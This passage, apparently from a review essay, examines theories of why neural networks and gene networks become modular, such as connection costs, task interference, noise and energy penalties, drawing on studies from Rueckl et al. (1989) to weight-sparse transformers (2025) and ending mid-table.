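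Shi and colleagues found functional modularity but did not test whether the specialised weights form groups with few connections between them, so the study provides little evidence about structural modularity. It also does not establish how much the penalty lowers accuracy, because the results are mostly reported relative to the full network trained with the same penalty. A part can keep nearly all of that network's accuracy even if the penalty has made the whole network less accurate.

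### Language models with almost no connections

The tasks so far are tiny by modern AI standards. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a stricter form of the idea on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of nonzero weights. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every layer to zero, gradually tightening the limit during the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They also limited how many units could be active at once, which restricts activity rather than wiring.

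Gao and colleagues trained the models to predict Python code, then chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activity. The circuits in sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling only the circuit severely damaged a model's performance on the task.

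The circuit for quotation marks has twelve nodes and nine connections, and a person can follow the whole process. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later part of the model uses the first unit to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes. One model computed how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. If this explanation was right, a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This result is stronger evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than a tidy diagram would be, because the prediction could have failed.

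A small circuit is not necessarily a module, because a module should also interact weakly with everything outside it. The quotation-mark and bracket circuits don't clearly meet that standard. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, but the circuit uses only nine of them, and the other 32 lead elsewhere. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model. The budget forced connectivity to be sparse, and each task came to depend on fewer parts, but neither result shows whether the whole model divides into clusters. Some units still took part in several unrelated tasks, especially in the more complicated circuits.

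The follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. That would make the sparse models easier to understand whether or not they contain modules.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They expect better methods to reduce the computation needed, but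 they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable dense ones.

Part of this inefficiency comes from the hardware and software, which handle dense tables of numbers much faster than sparse ones. A brain saves space and energy by leaving out a connection, but a computer saves neither if it stores the missing connection as a zero and still multiplies by it. A developer who wants to save money therefore has little reason to penalize connections.

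## Interference between tasks and the division of labour

A system might perform several tasks better if each task had its own parts, because when one part serves two tasks, a change that helps one may harm the other. On this theory, modules are useful right away, so it can explain them without a changing environment or a penalty on connections.

When a network is learning two tasks, one task may require a weight to rise while the other requires it to fall. Di Ferdinando, Calabretta and Parisi (2000) call this conflict neural interference in *Evolving Modular Architectures for Neural Networks*. They define a module as the set of connections that play a role in one task and no other, so their modules are functional as well as structural.

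### Two tasks pulling on one weight

A made-up network shows the conflict. A hidden unit, meaning one between the inputs and the outputs, receives a signal of 1 through a weight *w*. It passes the result to one output through a weight *u* and to another through a weight *v*. The first task requires an output of 1 and the second requires an output of −1, so the two losses are

½(uw − 1)² and ½(vw + 1)².

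Suppose *u* and *v* start at 1 and *w* starts at 0.5. The slope of the first loss with respect to *w* is −0.5, and the slope of the second is 1.5. The first task alone would raise *w*, and the second alone would lower it. The slopes add up to 1, so *w* falls, and the first output initially moves away from its target.

If *u* and *v* were fixed, the conflict would be permanent. The best compromise would be *w* = 0, which leaves both outputs wrong by 1. But if gradient descent can change all three weights, *v* eventually becomes negative and the tasks share the unit without conflict. Both outputs are then exactly right, with *w* at about 0.89, *u* at 1.13 and *v* at −1.13.

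Two tasks that share part of a network may conflict permanently, if that part cannot suit both, or temporarily, if it can suit both but takes longer to learn. Only a permanent conflict prevents a non-modular network from ever performing as well as a modular one. A temporary conflict matters if learning time is short or if training can get stuck.

### Recognising what and where

The best-known test was inspired by the primate brain, which identifies objects along one pathway and locates them along another. In *Why are “What” and “Where” Processed by Separate Cortical Visual Systems?*, Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989) asked whether this arrangement has a computational advantage. They trained small networks to do both jobs at once. The input was a five-by-five pixel grid showing one of nine shapes in one of nine positions, giving 81 images. Nine outputs indicated the shape and another nine the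 position.

All the networks had 18 hidden units. In some, every hidden unit connected to all 18 outputs. In others, some hidden units connected only to the "what" outputs and the rest only to the "where" outputs. The best network had 14 hidden units for "what", the harder task, and 4 for "where". It learned much better than the undivided network, although it had fewer weights (612 versus 774).

However, Rueckl and colleagues found that splitting the network helped only when both streams had enough units for their tasks. An even split would leave the harder task with too few units and the easier one with more than it needs. An undivided network avoids this problem because any hidden unit can serve either task.

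Di Ferdinando and colleagues objected that the researchers, rather than evolution or learning, had designed the modules. They made a similar objection to Jacobs and Jordan's early test of connection costs, because Jacobs and Jordan had fixed the units' positions in advance in a way that meant short connections would tend to separate the two tasks.

To avoid this, Di Ferdinando and colleagues let a genetic algorithm choose the layout. Each of the 18 hidden units had a gene that determined whether it connected to the "what" outputs, the "where" outputs or both. The AI Safety Camp team later criticised this study too for deciding the structure beforehand, but that criticism fits the 1989 experiment better. Here the experimenters limited each unit to three options, but the modular layout still had to evolve.

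In the first set of simulations, the weights evolved along with the layout. A population of 100 networks evolved for 10,000 generations, with the best 20 leaving five offspring each. The networks became fairly modular, with only about two hidden units on average serving both tasks, but they performed badly. Their total error was about 40, compared with almost zero for the best network that learned by gradient descent. Di Ferdinando and colleagues suggest three reasons:

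- A set of weights that works with one layout may be useless with another. When layout mutations were twice as common, the error rose to 60, and when they were very rare, it fell to 22.
- Early on, selection favoured networks that were good at the easier "where" task, and these had most of their hidden units assigned to it. Later mutations couldn't shift enough of those units to the "what" task.
- A helpful mutation in one module often arrived together with a harmful mutation in the other.

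The third problem is that modules don't prevent interference between mutations, even when they prevent it between tasks. In a network split 14 to 4, one module has 476 weights and the other has 136. Each offspring received random changes to about 10% of its weights, or about 48 in the first module and 14 in the second, and selection could only keep or reject all of them together. Gradient descent avoids this problem because it calculates a separate slope for every weight.

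In the second set of simulations, only the layout evolved. Each network started with random weights, learned by gradient descent, and reproduced according to its final error. The average network ended with 12.2 hidden units for "what", 4.7 for "where" and 1.1 for both, which is close to the best layout from 1989. Its total error was only 1.6. In *Genetic interference reduces the evolvability of modular and nonmodular visual neural networks*, Calabretta (2007) concludes that evolving the layout and learning the weights completely avoids interference between mutations.

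This is good evidence that modules can help gradient descent learn two tasks. But the genetic algorithm created the modules, so this isn't evidence that gradient descent will create them. Bullinaria notes in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* that ordinary gradient descent tends to spread the processing of both tasks over all the hidden units.

### When the advantage disappears

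The advantage of modules on this task also depends on the error measure. In Bullinaria's earlier simulations, modular networks evolved when learning and fitness both used squared error, as in the 1989 study. When both used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, even better networks evolved, and these were not modular. He reports that Hüsken, Igel and Toussaint found that the need to learn quickly strengthened selection for modules under squared error, but could not reproduce this under cross-entropy.

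Part of the reason may be that the two measures correct mistakes at very different speeds. Suppose an output unit squashes its total input into a value *y* between 0 and 1, using the standard S-shaped function, and the correct value is *t*. The slopes of the loss with respect to the total input are

squared error: (y − t) × y(1 − y)

cross-entropy: y − t.

If the correct value is 1 and the output is 0.01, the slope is about −0.01 under squared error and −0.99 under cross-entropy. A network trained with squared error therefore recovers slowly when one task has pushed the other task's output badly wrong, and separate modules would prevent some of those mistakes. Under cross-entropy, the network recovers quickly, so it gains less from separate modules.

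Bullinaria says that a competent learning algorithm should handle conflicting signals, and that forcing a network to be modular may prevent it from finding a better pattern of connections. His results suggest that the findings of the what-and-where experiments were partly due to a weakness of one training method. Modern classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy, so the 1989 result is a poor guide to what would help them.

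Bullinaria also describes a simulation with Bowers in which connections grew along chemical gradients. No modules appeared until the researchers limited the length of connections and placed the outputs for the two tasks far enough apart. In that simulation, interference alone was not enough to produce modules, which again depended partly on a layout the researchers had chosen.

### Genes that must hold two patterns

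Interference can also arise when one network has to do two jobs at different times or in different places. Nearly all of an animal's cells contain the same genes, but a liver cell and a nerve cell keep different ones active. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) proposed that having to produce different patterns of activity from the same genes could make gene networks modular. *Why Don't the Modules Dominate?* (Qin, Gedeon and McKay, 2018) describes and re-examines their model.

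Each gene in the model is either on (+1) or off (−1), and it can activate other genes, repress them or have no effect on them. At each step, a gene adds up the signals it receives, then turns on if the total is above zero and off otherwise. Selection first favours networks that can hold one pattern of activity, then networks that can hold both that pattern and a second one. In the main example, five of the ten genes have the same state in both patterns and the other five have opposite states.

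A connection between the two groups can then put a gene in the wrong state. Suppose gene 1 should be on in both patterns. It has activating connections from gene 2, which is also on in both, and from gene 6, which is on in the first pattern and off in the second. In the first pattern, the signals add up to 1 + 1 = 2, so gene 1 stays on. In the second, they add up to 1 − 1 = 0, so it turns off. Removing the connection from gene 6 keeps gene 1 on in both patterns.

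Espinosa-Soto and Wagner found that modules emerged after evolution added new patterns. As Qin and colleagues point out, this challenged the view that modules need goals that keep alternating, since in this model the old goals stay in force and one network can satisfy them all. But the model also contains some pressure towards sparse wiring, because its mutations tend to remove connections from genes with many regulators and add them to genes with few. The two tendencies balance at two regulators per gene.

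Even so, modular networks remained fairly rare in the evolving populations, whereas in nature a module that appears usually spreads through the whole species. Qin and colleagues investigated why. In their first attempt, modularity fell when they added the second pattern. Their algorithm always preserved its ten best networks and chose parents by competitions among three candidates. When they stopped preserving the best networks and made each network's chance of reproducing proportional to its fitness, modularity rose.

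Later tests confirmed that strong selection can hinder modularity. The average Q was 0.34 without preserved networks and 0.27 with them. It was 0.37 when two candidates competed at a time and 0.28 when ten did. These results fit Friedlander and colleagues' finding about very strict selection.

Letting networks exchange connections also raised Q, from 0.20 without exchange to 0.34 with the most effective kind. But that kind kept the two intended groups of genes intact, so the algorithm already had the right division built in.

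Qin and colleagues took 40 networks that had very high fitness but low modularity and deleted every connection between the two groups of genes. This made 24 of the networks fitter. The algorithm hadn't found these better modular solutions, even though they were only a few deletions away, fitness usually rose steadily along the path to them, and the mutations were biased towards deletion.

The fitness formula suggests one reason. To score a network, the algorithm disturbs a pattern at random 75 times and checks how well the network restores it. If *g* is the average recovery score, from 0 to 1, then

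fitness = 1 − e^(−3g).

Perfect recovery gives the maximum fitness, about 0.9502. One of the 40 networks rose from 0.9472 to this maximum when it lost a fifth of its connections, but its chance of reproducing rose by only about 0.3%. The gain from deleting one connection would be smaller still. The algorithm draws new disturbances every generation, and the resulting fluctuations in fitness can easily hide such a gain. Qin and colleagues also suspect that these fluctuations hide the path.

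Yet the fluctuations seem to be necessary for modules to appear. When a standard genetic algorithm used the same disturbances in every generation, populations got stuck among equally fit networks and did not become modular. Qin and colleagues admit they don't fully understand the problem, and they doubt it is a good test for comparing algorithms.

They also report that the fittest networks were less modular but fitter than the most modular ones. This comparison is less informative because they had picked the fittest network in each run, so the most modular ones could at best have tied with it on fitness. The deletion experiment is better evidence about whether connections between groups within a network help. It suggests that many of these connections are slightly harmful and that selection is too weak to remove them.

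### Why a cell can't do everything

Commenters on the AI Safety Camp team's 2022 review of these theories discussed how often one part cannot suit two tasks. One compared a cell to a chemical plant with a single well-mixed tank. An engineer might manage to make two chemicals in the same tank, but eleven would be much harder, because each reaction works best at its own acidity and salt concentration. Several tanks would give each reaction the conditions it needs.

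Cells face similar trade-offs. The commenter gave the example of acid-producing stomach cells, which need a steady potassium concentration, whereas a nerve cell changes its potassium concentration whenever it fires. A cell has only one potassium concentration at a time, so it could not do both jobs well.

A member of the team replied that evolution might have found a cell that signals in some other way. The space of possible designs is enormous, and people have often been wrong about what can't work together in neural networks. Small networks commonly connect everything to everything and still perform well, sometimes better than designs with a part for each subtask. The team member conceded that modules might look better if a system also had to be robust.

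The commenter answered that even if a single tank could make everything, it would do so less efficiently. This seems right for cells, where physical limits such as a shared salt concentration make some conflicts permanent, but it is less convincing for networks. A unit has only one level of activity at a time, but every unit that receives its signal can give it a different weight, as *u* and *v* do in the example above. With enough units, a network has many ways to work around a conflict. If so, scarcity should matter more for networks than interference by itself.

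The commenter also separated the question of why one cell doesn't both pump blood and digest food from the question of why the cells that pump blood aren't scattered among those that digest food. Conflicting chemical requirements might explain why the cells specialise, while their grouping has more to do with logistics, such as the need to bring food to the digestive cells. Ordinary artificial networks have no such logistics, so there is less reason for specialised units to form a separate cluster.

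### Specialised units in networks that learn many tasks

In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) provided an influential example of specialisation without any modular layout. They trained single recurrent networks simultaneously on 20 tasks of the kind psychologists use to study memory and decision-making. The networks learned all the tasks, and their units formed clusters according to the tasks in which they were active. The networks could perform some tasks by combining the instructions for others, so they seemed to reuse parts of their solutions.

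These clusters don't necessarily show up in the wiring. Liu and colleagues note that in recurrent networks of this kind, units with the same role are not especially strongly connected to each other, which is why they added a penalty on distance. *Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks* (2023) cites recent work suggesting that different modules specialise in patterns of activity that several tasks share, rather than in whole tasks.

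The similarity between tasks seems to affect how much of a network's resources they share. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* trained 20 networks on five decision tasks. Four of the tasks produced largely overlapping patterns of activity. The fifth task presented its options one after another, so the network had to remember them, and it produced an almost entirely separate pattern. This roughly matches the interference theory, which predicts that tasks with compatible demands share resources and a task with different demands gets its own.

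But the tasks alone don't determine whether a network specialises. In *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, Johnston and Fusi studied networks whose correct response to a stimulus depended on the context. Individual units specialised only if the network's activity had a particular structure before training. Other networks either didn't specialise or showed specialisation only across whole groups of units. Networks with either kind of specialisation could learn new tasks quickly. A selection theorem about specialisation would therefore have to include the network's starting point as well as its tasks.

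### Whether separate modules specialise

If units can specialise without forming separate modules, building separate modules might not be enough to make them specialise. Béna and Goodman (2024) tested this in *Dynamics of Specialization in Neural Modules Under Resource Constraints* by building networks with two recurrent modules, without assigning either one a function. Each module had 25 units, all connected to each other. In the main test, each module received an image of a different handwritten digit.

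The network had to report one of the two digits, and which one depended on whether they had the same parity. A module therefore had to recognise its own digit but needed only one bit of information about the other, whether it was odd or even. The task therefore seems ideal for a division of labour.

Béna and Goodman varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that the network actually had. All the connections inside the modules were present, so the share of connections inside modules was 1/(1 + p). The share expected by chance was ½, which gives

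Q = 1/(1 + p) − ½ = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p).

To measure specialisation, the researchers froze each trained network and trained a separate small network to recognise each digit from one module's activity. The specialisation score was 1 if the first module's activity revealed only the first digit and the second module's revealed only the second, and 0 if each module's activity revealed both digits equally well. Two other measures, based on ablation and on correlations in activity, gave similar results.

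The modules specialised only weakly even when Q was above 0.4, and specialisation rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum of ½. The formula helps explain this, because at a Q of 0.4, *p* is 1/9, which still leaves about 69 connections in each direction. Those can carry far more than one bit, so each module can receive a lot of information about the other's digit. Cutting the connections to six in each direction raises Q only to 0.49 but greatly restricts what the modules can share.

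So a high Q does not guarantee specialisation, even on a task designed for it. Béna and Goodman then looked for conditions that made specialisation stronger:

- Smaller modules and fewer connections between them both helped. When both modules saw both digits, the size of the modules mattered most, and specialisation appeared once one module was too small to recognise both digits by itself.
- Specialisation was weaker when the two digits were often the same, since knowing one digit then helped to identify the other.
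- It was stronger when the modules saw letters from two different sets, because learning to recognise one set was less useful for the other.
- It was also stronger when the modules shared an output than when they competed to give the answer.

In the competing version, one module often made all the decisions using information from the other. The score missed this division of labour because the deciding module needed information about both digits. Measures of specialisation can therefore be misleading when they rely on categories that the experimenter chose beforehand.

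Specialisation also changed while a network was processing a single pair of images. Modules with many connections between them were specialised at first, but became much less so as soon as they communicated. When the images were noisy, specialisation kept falling, since each new exchange carried more information. When only one digit had appeared, both modules began to represent it. The function a researcher assigns to a module may therefore depend on when during processing they measure it.

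### Scarce units and growing networks

These results are compatible with the 1989 experiment, where splitting a network helped only if both streams had enough units, because the two studies addressed different questions. The 1989 experiment tested how well a network performs after someone has assigned its units to tasks, and a stream that is too small for its task will do badly. Béna and Goodman asked whether modules take on different roles when nobody assigns them, and a module with more units than it needs is under little pressure to leave any of the work to the other.

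In *Emergence of Modular Structure in the Recurrent Neural Network*, Wu and Gu (2024) found a similar effect of scarcity on wiring. They trained recurrent networks on different numbers of tasks, drawn from the 20 that Yang and colleagues used, and computed Q from the sizes of the trained weights. More tasks led to a higher Q in networks with 25 or 16 units, but the number of tasks had no clear effect in networks with 64 or 32. The smaller networks also had trouble learning all their tasks, so the increase in modularity came with worse performance.

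Wu and Gu also compared networks that grew during training with networks that had 800 connections throughout. The growing networks had 84 units and started with no connections, then gained ten after every 500 batches of training data until they reached 800. They ended up more modular than the comparison networks, whether new connections favoured nearby units, were random, or followed a mixture of the two rules.

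One possible reason is that the earliest connections come to perform the most important functions, and later ones develop around them. A less interesting possibility is that the later connections had less time to become strong. Q would then depend mainly on the early connections and might be higher just because there are fewer of them. The study measured only wiring, so it doesn't establish whether the modules did different tasks.

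Whether a network learns tasks together or in sequence may also affect its modularity. *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, a preprint, compares recurrent networks that learned one task, several tasks together, or several tasks in sequence. Learning several tasks together raised modularity, especially when there were more tasks than the network could easily handle, and learning them in sequence raised it further. The networks that learned in sequence also kept performing well after the researchers removed some of their connections. The effect of sequential learning on modularity resembles that of changing goals, but the network has to accumulate tasks rather than switch between them.

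### Function before structure

In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) examined whether specialisation or modular wiring comes first. They trained recurrent networks to remember two independent bits. Brief signals turned each bit on or off, and the network had to hold each bit's value until its next signal. Before training, they divided the units into two equal groups without assigning either group a bit. They then penalised mutual information between the groups, which measures how much one group's activity reveals about the other's.

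With the penalty, each group usually specialised in one bit, whereas most units responded to both without it. Functional separation appeared within the first 300 training steps, but the wiring separated more gradually. Tomoda and colleagues suggest that specialisation probably drives changes in structure, both in these networks and in developing brains.

The training penalty acted directly on activity, so it's natural that activity separated first. The timing also comes from only half of the runs. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, the published version of the study, reports that 10 of the 20 networks failed to develop clearly modular wiring. In one representative failure, a single group handled both bits while the other produced mostly noise. Two groups share no information if one does nothing useful, so the network could satisfy the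 penalty without dividing the work.

All 20 networks without the penalty also learned the task, and their average error of 0.166 was not significantly different from the 0.146 of the networks with the penalty. If mixing the two bits had caused serious interference, separating them should have helped more. The team member who doubted the chemical-tank argument seems to have been right, at least on this task, that a small network can mix its jobs and still do them well.

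Results on a second task, separating two signals that the researchers had added together, suggest how a division of labour could lead to modular wiring. Without weight decay, the activity of the two groups still separated but their wiring hardly did, with a Q of 0.013. With weight decay, Q rose to 0.088, which is still low. Weight decay doesn't favour either mixed or separate solutions when both incur the same penalty, but it does shrink weights that have stopped being useful. Once two groups do different jobs, many of the connections between them may no longer be useful.

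## Noise and the cost of activity

Most of the networks described so far had reliable parts and no penalty for activity. Biological neurons are noisy and use energy to fire, and both facts could favour modules. An error can spread along any connection, so removing connections between unrelated parts limits how far it spreads. A unit that represents two things at once may also use more energy than separate units would. Like connection costs, these pressures apply in every generation.

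### Computing with unreliable parts

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann observed that organisms usually keep working when one of their parts fails, while the computers of his time did not. He worked out how to build reliable computing systems from unreliable components. In *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023) tested whether evolution would produce such designs by itself.

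The study used Boolean networks, which biologists often use to model gene regulation. Each node is either 0 or 1, and a table gives its next value from the current values of a few other nodes. After each step, noise flipped each node with a probability of about 1%. A network received its input as the starting values of certain nodes, ran for several steps and then had to have the right answer in its output nodes. The number of steps varied, so the network had to hold the answer instead of passing through it. Fitness depended only on how often the answer was right.

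McCourt and colleagues began with single logic gates, AND and XOR, and evolved 150 populations from random starting networks. Noise flipped each node at a rate of 1%. More than 80% of the populations ended with an error rate below the noise rate, and the median error rate was nearly ten times lower than the noise rate. Most achieved this with an error-correcting code, in which the whole network settled into one of two patterns, one for each answer, that differed at nearly every node. If noise flipped one node out of eight, the network was still much closer to the right pattern than to the wrong one, and it returned to the right one within a step or two.

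A single gate has no separate subtasks, so these networks had little visible structure. The next task was to compute two ANDs that shared no inputs. With noise, the networks split into two unconnected halves, one for each AND. Without noise, and with all other settings unchanged, they resembled random networks. When the two ANDs shared an input, the networks usually formed two modules connected only by links that carried the shared input.

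McCourt and colleagues suggest that noise favours modules because errors spread further in densely connected networks. If a node depends on four others, the chance that noise has just flipped at least one of them is about 3.9%. If it also depends on four nodes from an unrelated task, the chance rises to 7.7%, and the extra connections bring no benefit.

However, noise doesn't always favour fewer connections. *The Role of Computation in Complex Regulatory Networks* points out that a Boolean network can also resist noise by adding connections that process the same information in parallel. The evolved error-correcting codes rely on redundancy too. Noise may therefore favour redundancy within a task and separation between tasks, which together make a module.

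The comparison with and without noise is clean, but the evidence is weaker for modules than for error correction. The 150 populations evolved single gates, whereas McCourt and colleagues mainly present example networks for the tasks with several parts. Those tasks are also very small and divide very neatly into parts.

Error correction also affected evolvability. Among networks that computed AND, those with an error-correcting code survived three mutations in a row about as often as those without one survived a single mutation. The networks with a code could therefore accumulate harmless mutations and reach a wider range of designs. Under noise, the first error correction is useful immediately, so selection favors it, and it could then make further improvements easier to find.

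### Noise that grows with activity

To find out whether noise would also produce modules under gradient descent, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained ordinary layered networks on a task with four inputs and four outputs. Each output had to be a different, randomly generated curve of one input:

y₁ = f₁(x₁), y₂ = f₂(x₂), y₃ = f₃(x₃), y₄ = f₄(x₄).

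The inputs were random numbers between −2 and 2. The network had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 units. It could solve the task with four separate pathways or by mixing the inputs in its early layers and unmixing them later.

During training, the researchers added random noise to the activity *h* of each unit. Its average was zero and its variance was

σ²|h|^α,

where σ sets the strength of the noise and α sets how quickly it grows with activity. If α is 0, the noise is the same size for every unit. An α of 1 resembles the firing of some real neurons, whose variability grows in proportion to their average firing rate. This is known as Poisson noise. If α is 2, the noise is proportional to the activity itself. With σ = 0.1, a unit with an activity of 4 has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 in the three cases, and a unit with an activity of 0.25 has noise of 0.1,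 0.05 or 0.025.

Qian and colleagues didn't use Q to look for modules. They compared the units in each layer by their incoming weights, ignoring the signs. Two units had a similarity of 1 if they drew on the same inputs in the same proportions and 0 if they had no inputs in common. The researchers put these similarities in a table S and computed the matrix

L = I − D⁻¹S,

where I is the identity matrix and D⁻¹ divides each row of S by its total. Each row of D⁻¹S then adds up to 1, so it can be read as the probabilities that a marker on one unit will hop to each of the others or stay put. If the units form separate groups, the marker can never leave the group in which it starts. The eigenvalues of L, the factors by which it scales certain special vectors, include one 0 for each such group.

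For example, if two units receive only the first input and two receive only the second, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the two zeros indicate two groups. If all four units receive both inputs equally, the eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the single zero indicates one group. The separation is never perfect in a trained network, so Qian and colleagues looked for the largest gap between successive eigenvalues. Four modules should produce four eigenvalues near 0 and then a jump.

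The networks developed four clear modules when α was 1 or 2, but not when it was 0 or when there was no noise. Modules also did not appear in a linear control with α = 2, which only had to copy its four inputs. The control lacked both nonlinearity and biases (constants added to each unit's input), so it doesn't separate their effects.

### Turning the noise into a penalty

The effect of the noise on the loss is easy to calculate for a network with one hidden layer. Let *wᵢⱼ* be the weight from hidden unit *j* to output *i*. If noise changes the activity of unit *j* by ηⱼ, it changes output *i* by

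Σⱼ wᵢⱼηⱼ.

This change is zero on average, so the noise adds its variance to the expected squared error and has no other effect on it. The noise in different units is independent, so the variances simply add up:

added loss = σ² Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ² |hⱼ|^α.

The added loss is therefore large when very active units have large outgoing weights. Training can reduce it by lowering either the activity or the weights.

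If α is 0, the activity term equals 1 for every unit, and the penalty becomes σ² times the sum of the squared outgoing weights. This is an ordinary squared-weight penalty, and it is the same for mixed and separate wiring in the earlier rotation example. This explains why constant noise did not produce modules.

In a linear network without biases, an α of 2 doesn't help either. If the inputs are independent and centred on zero, the average of *hⱼ*² is proportional to the sum of the squared weights into unit *j*. The penalty is then a product of squared incoming and outgoing weights, and in the rotation example is again the same for both kinds of wiring.

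But nonlinearity isn't always necessary. Qian and colleagues found modules in a linear network with Poisson noise when only one input was non-zero at a time. A unit's activity is then the size of one incoming weight times that input, so the penalty depends on the absolute values of the incoming weights. Their sum is smaller when the wiring is unmixed.

For deeper networks, Qian and colleagues summed the same expression over all layers and used the sum as a regulariser, without adding noise. The sum ignores how errors carry over from one layer to later ones, but the regulariser still produced modules when α was 1 or 2. It worked less well with activation functions that level off at high inputs, as Qian and colleagues had predicted.

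A simpler penalty on squared activity also produced modules, but it left some units permanently inactive. The combined penalty avoids this because it hardly penalises a unit with small outgoing weights, so the unit can become active again. Dropout, a common training technique that randomly sets units' activity to zero, also produced modules when applied to each unit 5% of the time. It acts much like noise with α = 2, since setting a unit's activity to zero causes an error as large as that activity.

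With the regulariser, the trained network mixed signals only where the task required it. In one variant of the task, two of the four curves depended on mixtures of the second and third inputs. The network combined those inputs in its first layer and kept four separate pathways after that. In another variant, the mixing had to happen after the curves had been computed, and the network did it in the last layer.

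### The price of modules and what they are good for

Noise makes learning harder. As Qian and colleagues increased the noise level σ, the modules became clearer, but the error rose, even when they switched the noise off for testing. They chose σ = 0.1 as a reasonable balance. The regulariser is meant to make the modules clearer without adding noise.

Even with the penalty, the number of training examples required for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of inputs. To discover that the first output doesn't depend on the second input, a network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the second input makes no difference. If it needs examples in each of five intervals of every input's range, there are 25 combinations of intervals to cover with two inputs, 625 with four and 390,625 with eight. A learner that knew about the separate pathways beforehand would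 need only enough examples to learn one curve, because it could learn all four from the same examples. The penalty therefore helps a network find a modular solution when there is enough data to identify one, but it doesn't reduce the amount of data needed.

With enough examples, networks trained with the regulariser resisted noise better than networks trained with weight decay, and the advantage appeared at about the same time as the modules. A mixed network may rely on unwanted effects cancelling out, which noise disrupts. The result is unsurprising because the regulariser is an estimate of the error that noise causes. Some of the robustness could come from smaller activities and weights rather than from modularity.

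The most striking benefit came from networks built with modules from the start. Each of the two inputs had its own module, and a final part combined the results. These networks learned a bell-shaped surface from examples in which both inputs had the same sign, and were then tested on inputs with opposite signs. Their error was about the same on the new combinations as on the training examples. Fully connected networks did much worse on the new combinations, as did networks with the same narrow point in the middle but no separation before it.

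Modules help here because each one has been trained on the full range of its own input, and only the combinations are new. But two or three of every 20 modular networks learned a different surface that fitted the training examples and was badly wrong elsewhere. These networks also used only weight decay, so the experiment shows what modules can do once they exist, not that noise or the new regulariser would lead to the same generalisation.

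### Why representing two things at once can cost more

The energy argument starts from the fact that a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. Many artificial networks have the same restriction because their activation function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) showed that when activity can't be negative, penalizing energy use can lead each unit to represent only one thing.

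In their theory, a unit's activity is a weighted sum of several independent factors, such as an animal's position and the location of an object, plus a constant. The factors vary symmetrically around zero. Energy is the average of the squared activity, added up over the units, which works out as

energy = total variance + sum of the squared constants.

The total variance is fixed, since otherwise a network could save energy by representing nothing. The network can therefore save energy only by lowering the constants, and it can lower each one only as far as it can without letting that unit's activity go below zero.

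Suppose *x* and *y* are independent and each is equally likely to be −1 or 1. Two units that represent them separately have activities x + 1 and y + 1, so the squared constants add up to 2. Rotating the signals by 45 degrees gives units that instead represent 0.71(x + y) and 0.71(x − y). Each of these can fall to −1.41, so each unit needs a constant of 1.41, and the squared constants add up to 4. The total variance is 2 in both cases, so the energy is 4 for the separate code and 6 for the mixed code.

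Whittington and colleagues proved that, for any number of such factors, no unit responds to more than one factor in the lowest-energy linear codes. This is a selection theorem about functional specialisation. In a layer that receives the factors directly, it also implies sparse wiring, because each unit has at most one non-zero incoming weight.

In the paper's simulations with linear networks, units specialised only when the researchers required activity to be non-negative and penalised both activity and weights. Without the weight penalty, a network could shrink all its activity and compensate with larger outgoing weights. In deeper networks that received distorted versions of the factors, the early layers stayed mixed and only the later layers separated the factors. Language models show some specialisation without an energy penalty, so specialisation doesn't always require one.

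A corrected version of the paper narrows the theory considerably. One theorem, as published, did not require the code to be linear, and it is false without that requirement. The correction gives a counterexample in which *x* and *y* are independent and spread evenly between −1 and 1. A nonlinear network can use two units for each signal, one active when the signal is positive and the other when it is negative. Neither unit needs a constant, so the energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with outgoing weights of the same total size. The energy is the same whether the pairs of units represent *x* and *y* themselves or rotated mixtures of them, so minimising energy no longer favours separation.

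ReLU networks can easily form such pairs, so for them the evidence comes from experiments rather than the theorem. Qian and colleagues' networks may have separated anyway because their targets were curves of single inputs. A unit whose response bends along a mixture of two inputs does little to help build a curve that depends on only one.

### The range of combinations

The original theory also assumed that the factors were statistically independent, which is rarely true outside a simulation. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) found in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* that this assumption is stricter than necessary. Modularity depends mostly on which combinations of factor values can occur, not on how often they occur.

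The table compares the separate and mixed codes from the earlier example for three sets of data.

| Possible values of (x, y) | Correlation | Energy of separate code | Energy of mixed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), equally likely | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| The same four, but 40% each for the two with matching signs and 10% each for the others | 0.6 | 4 | 6 |
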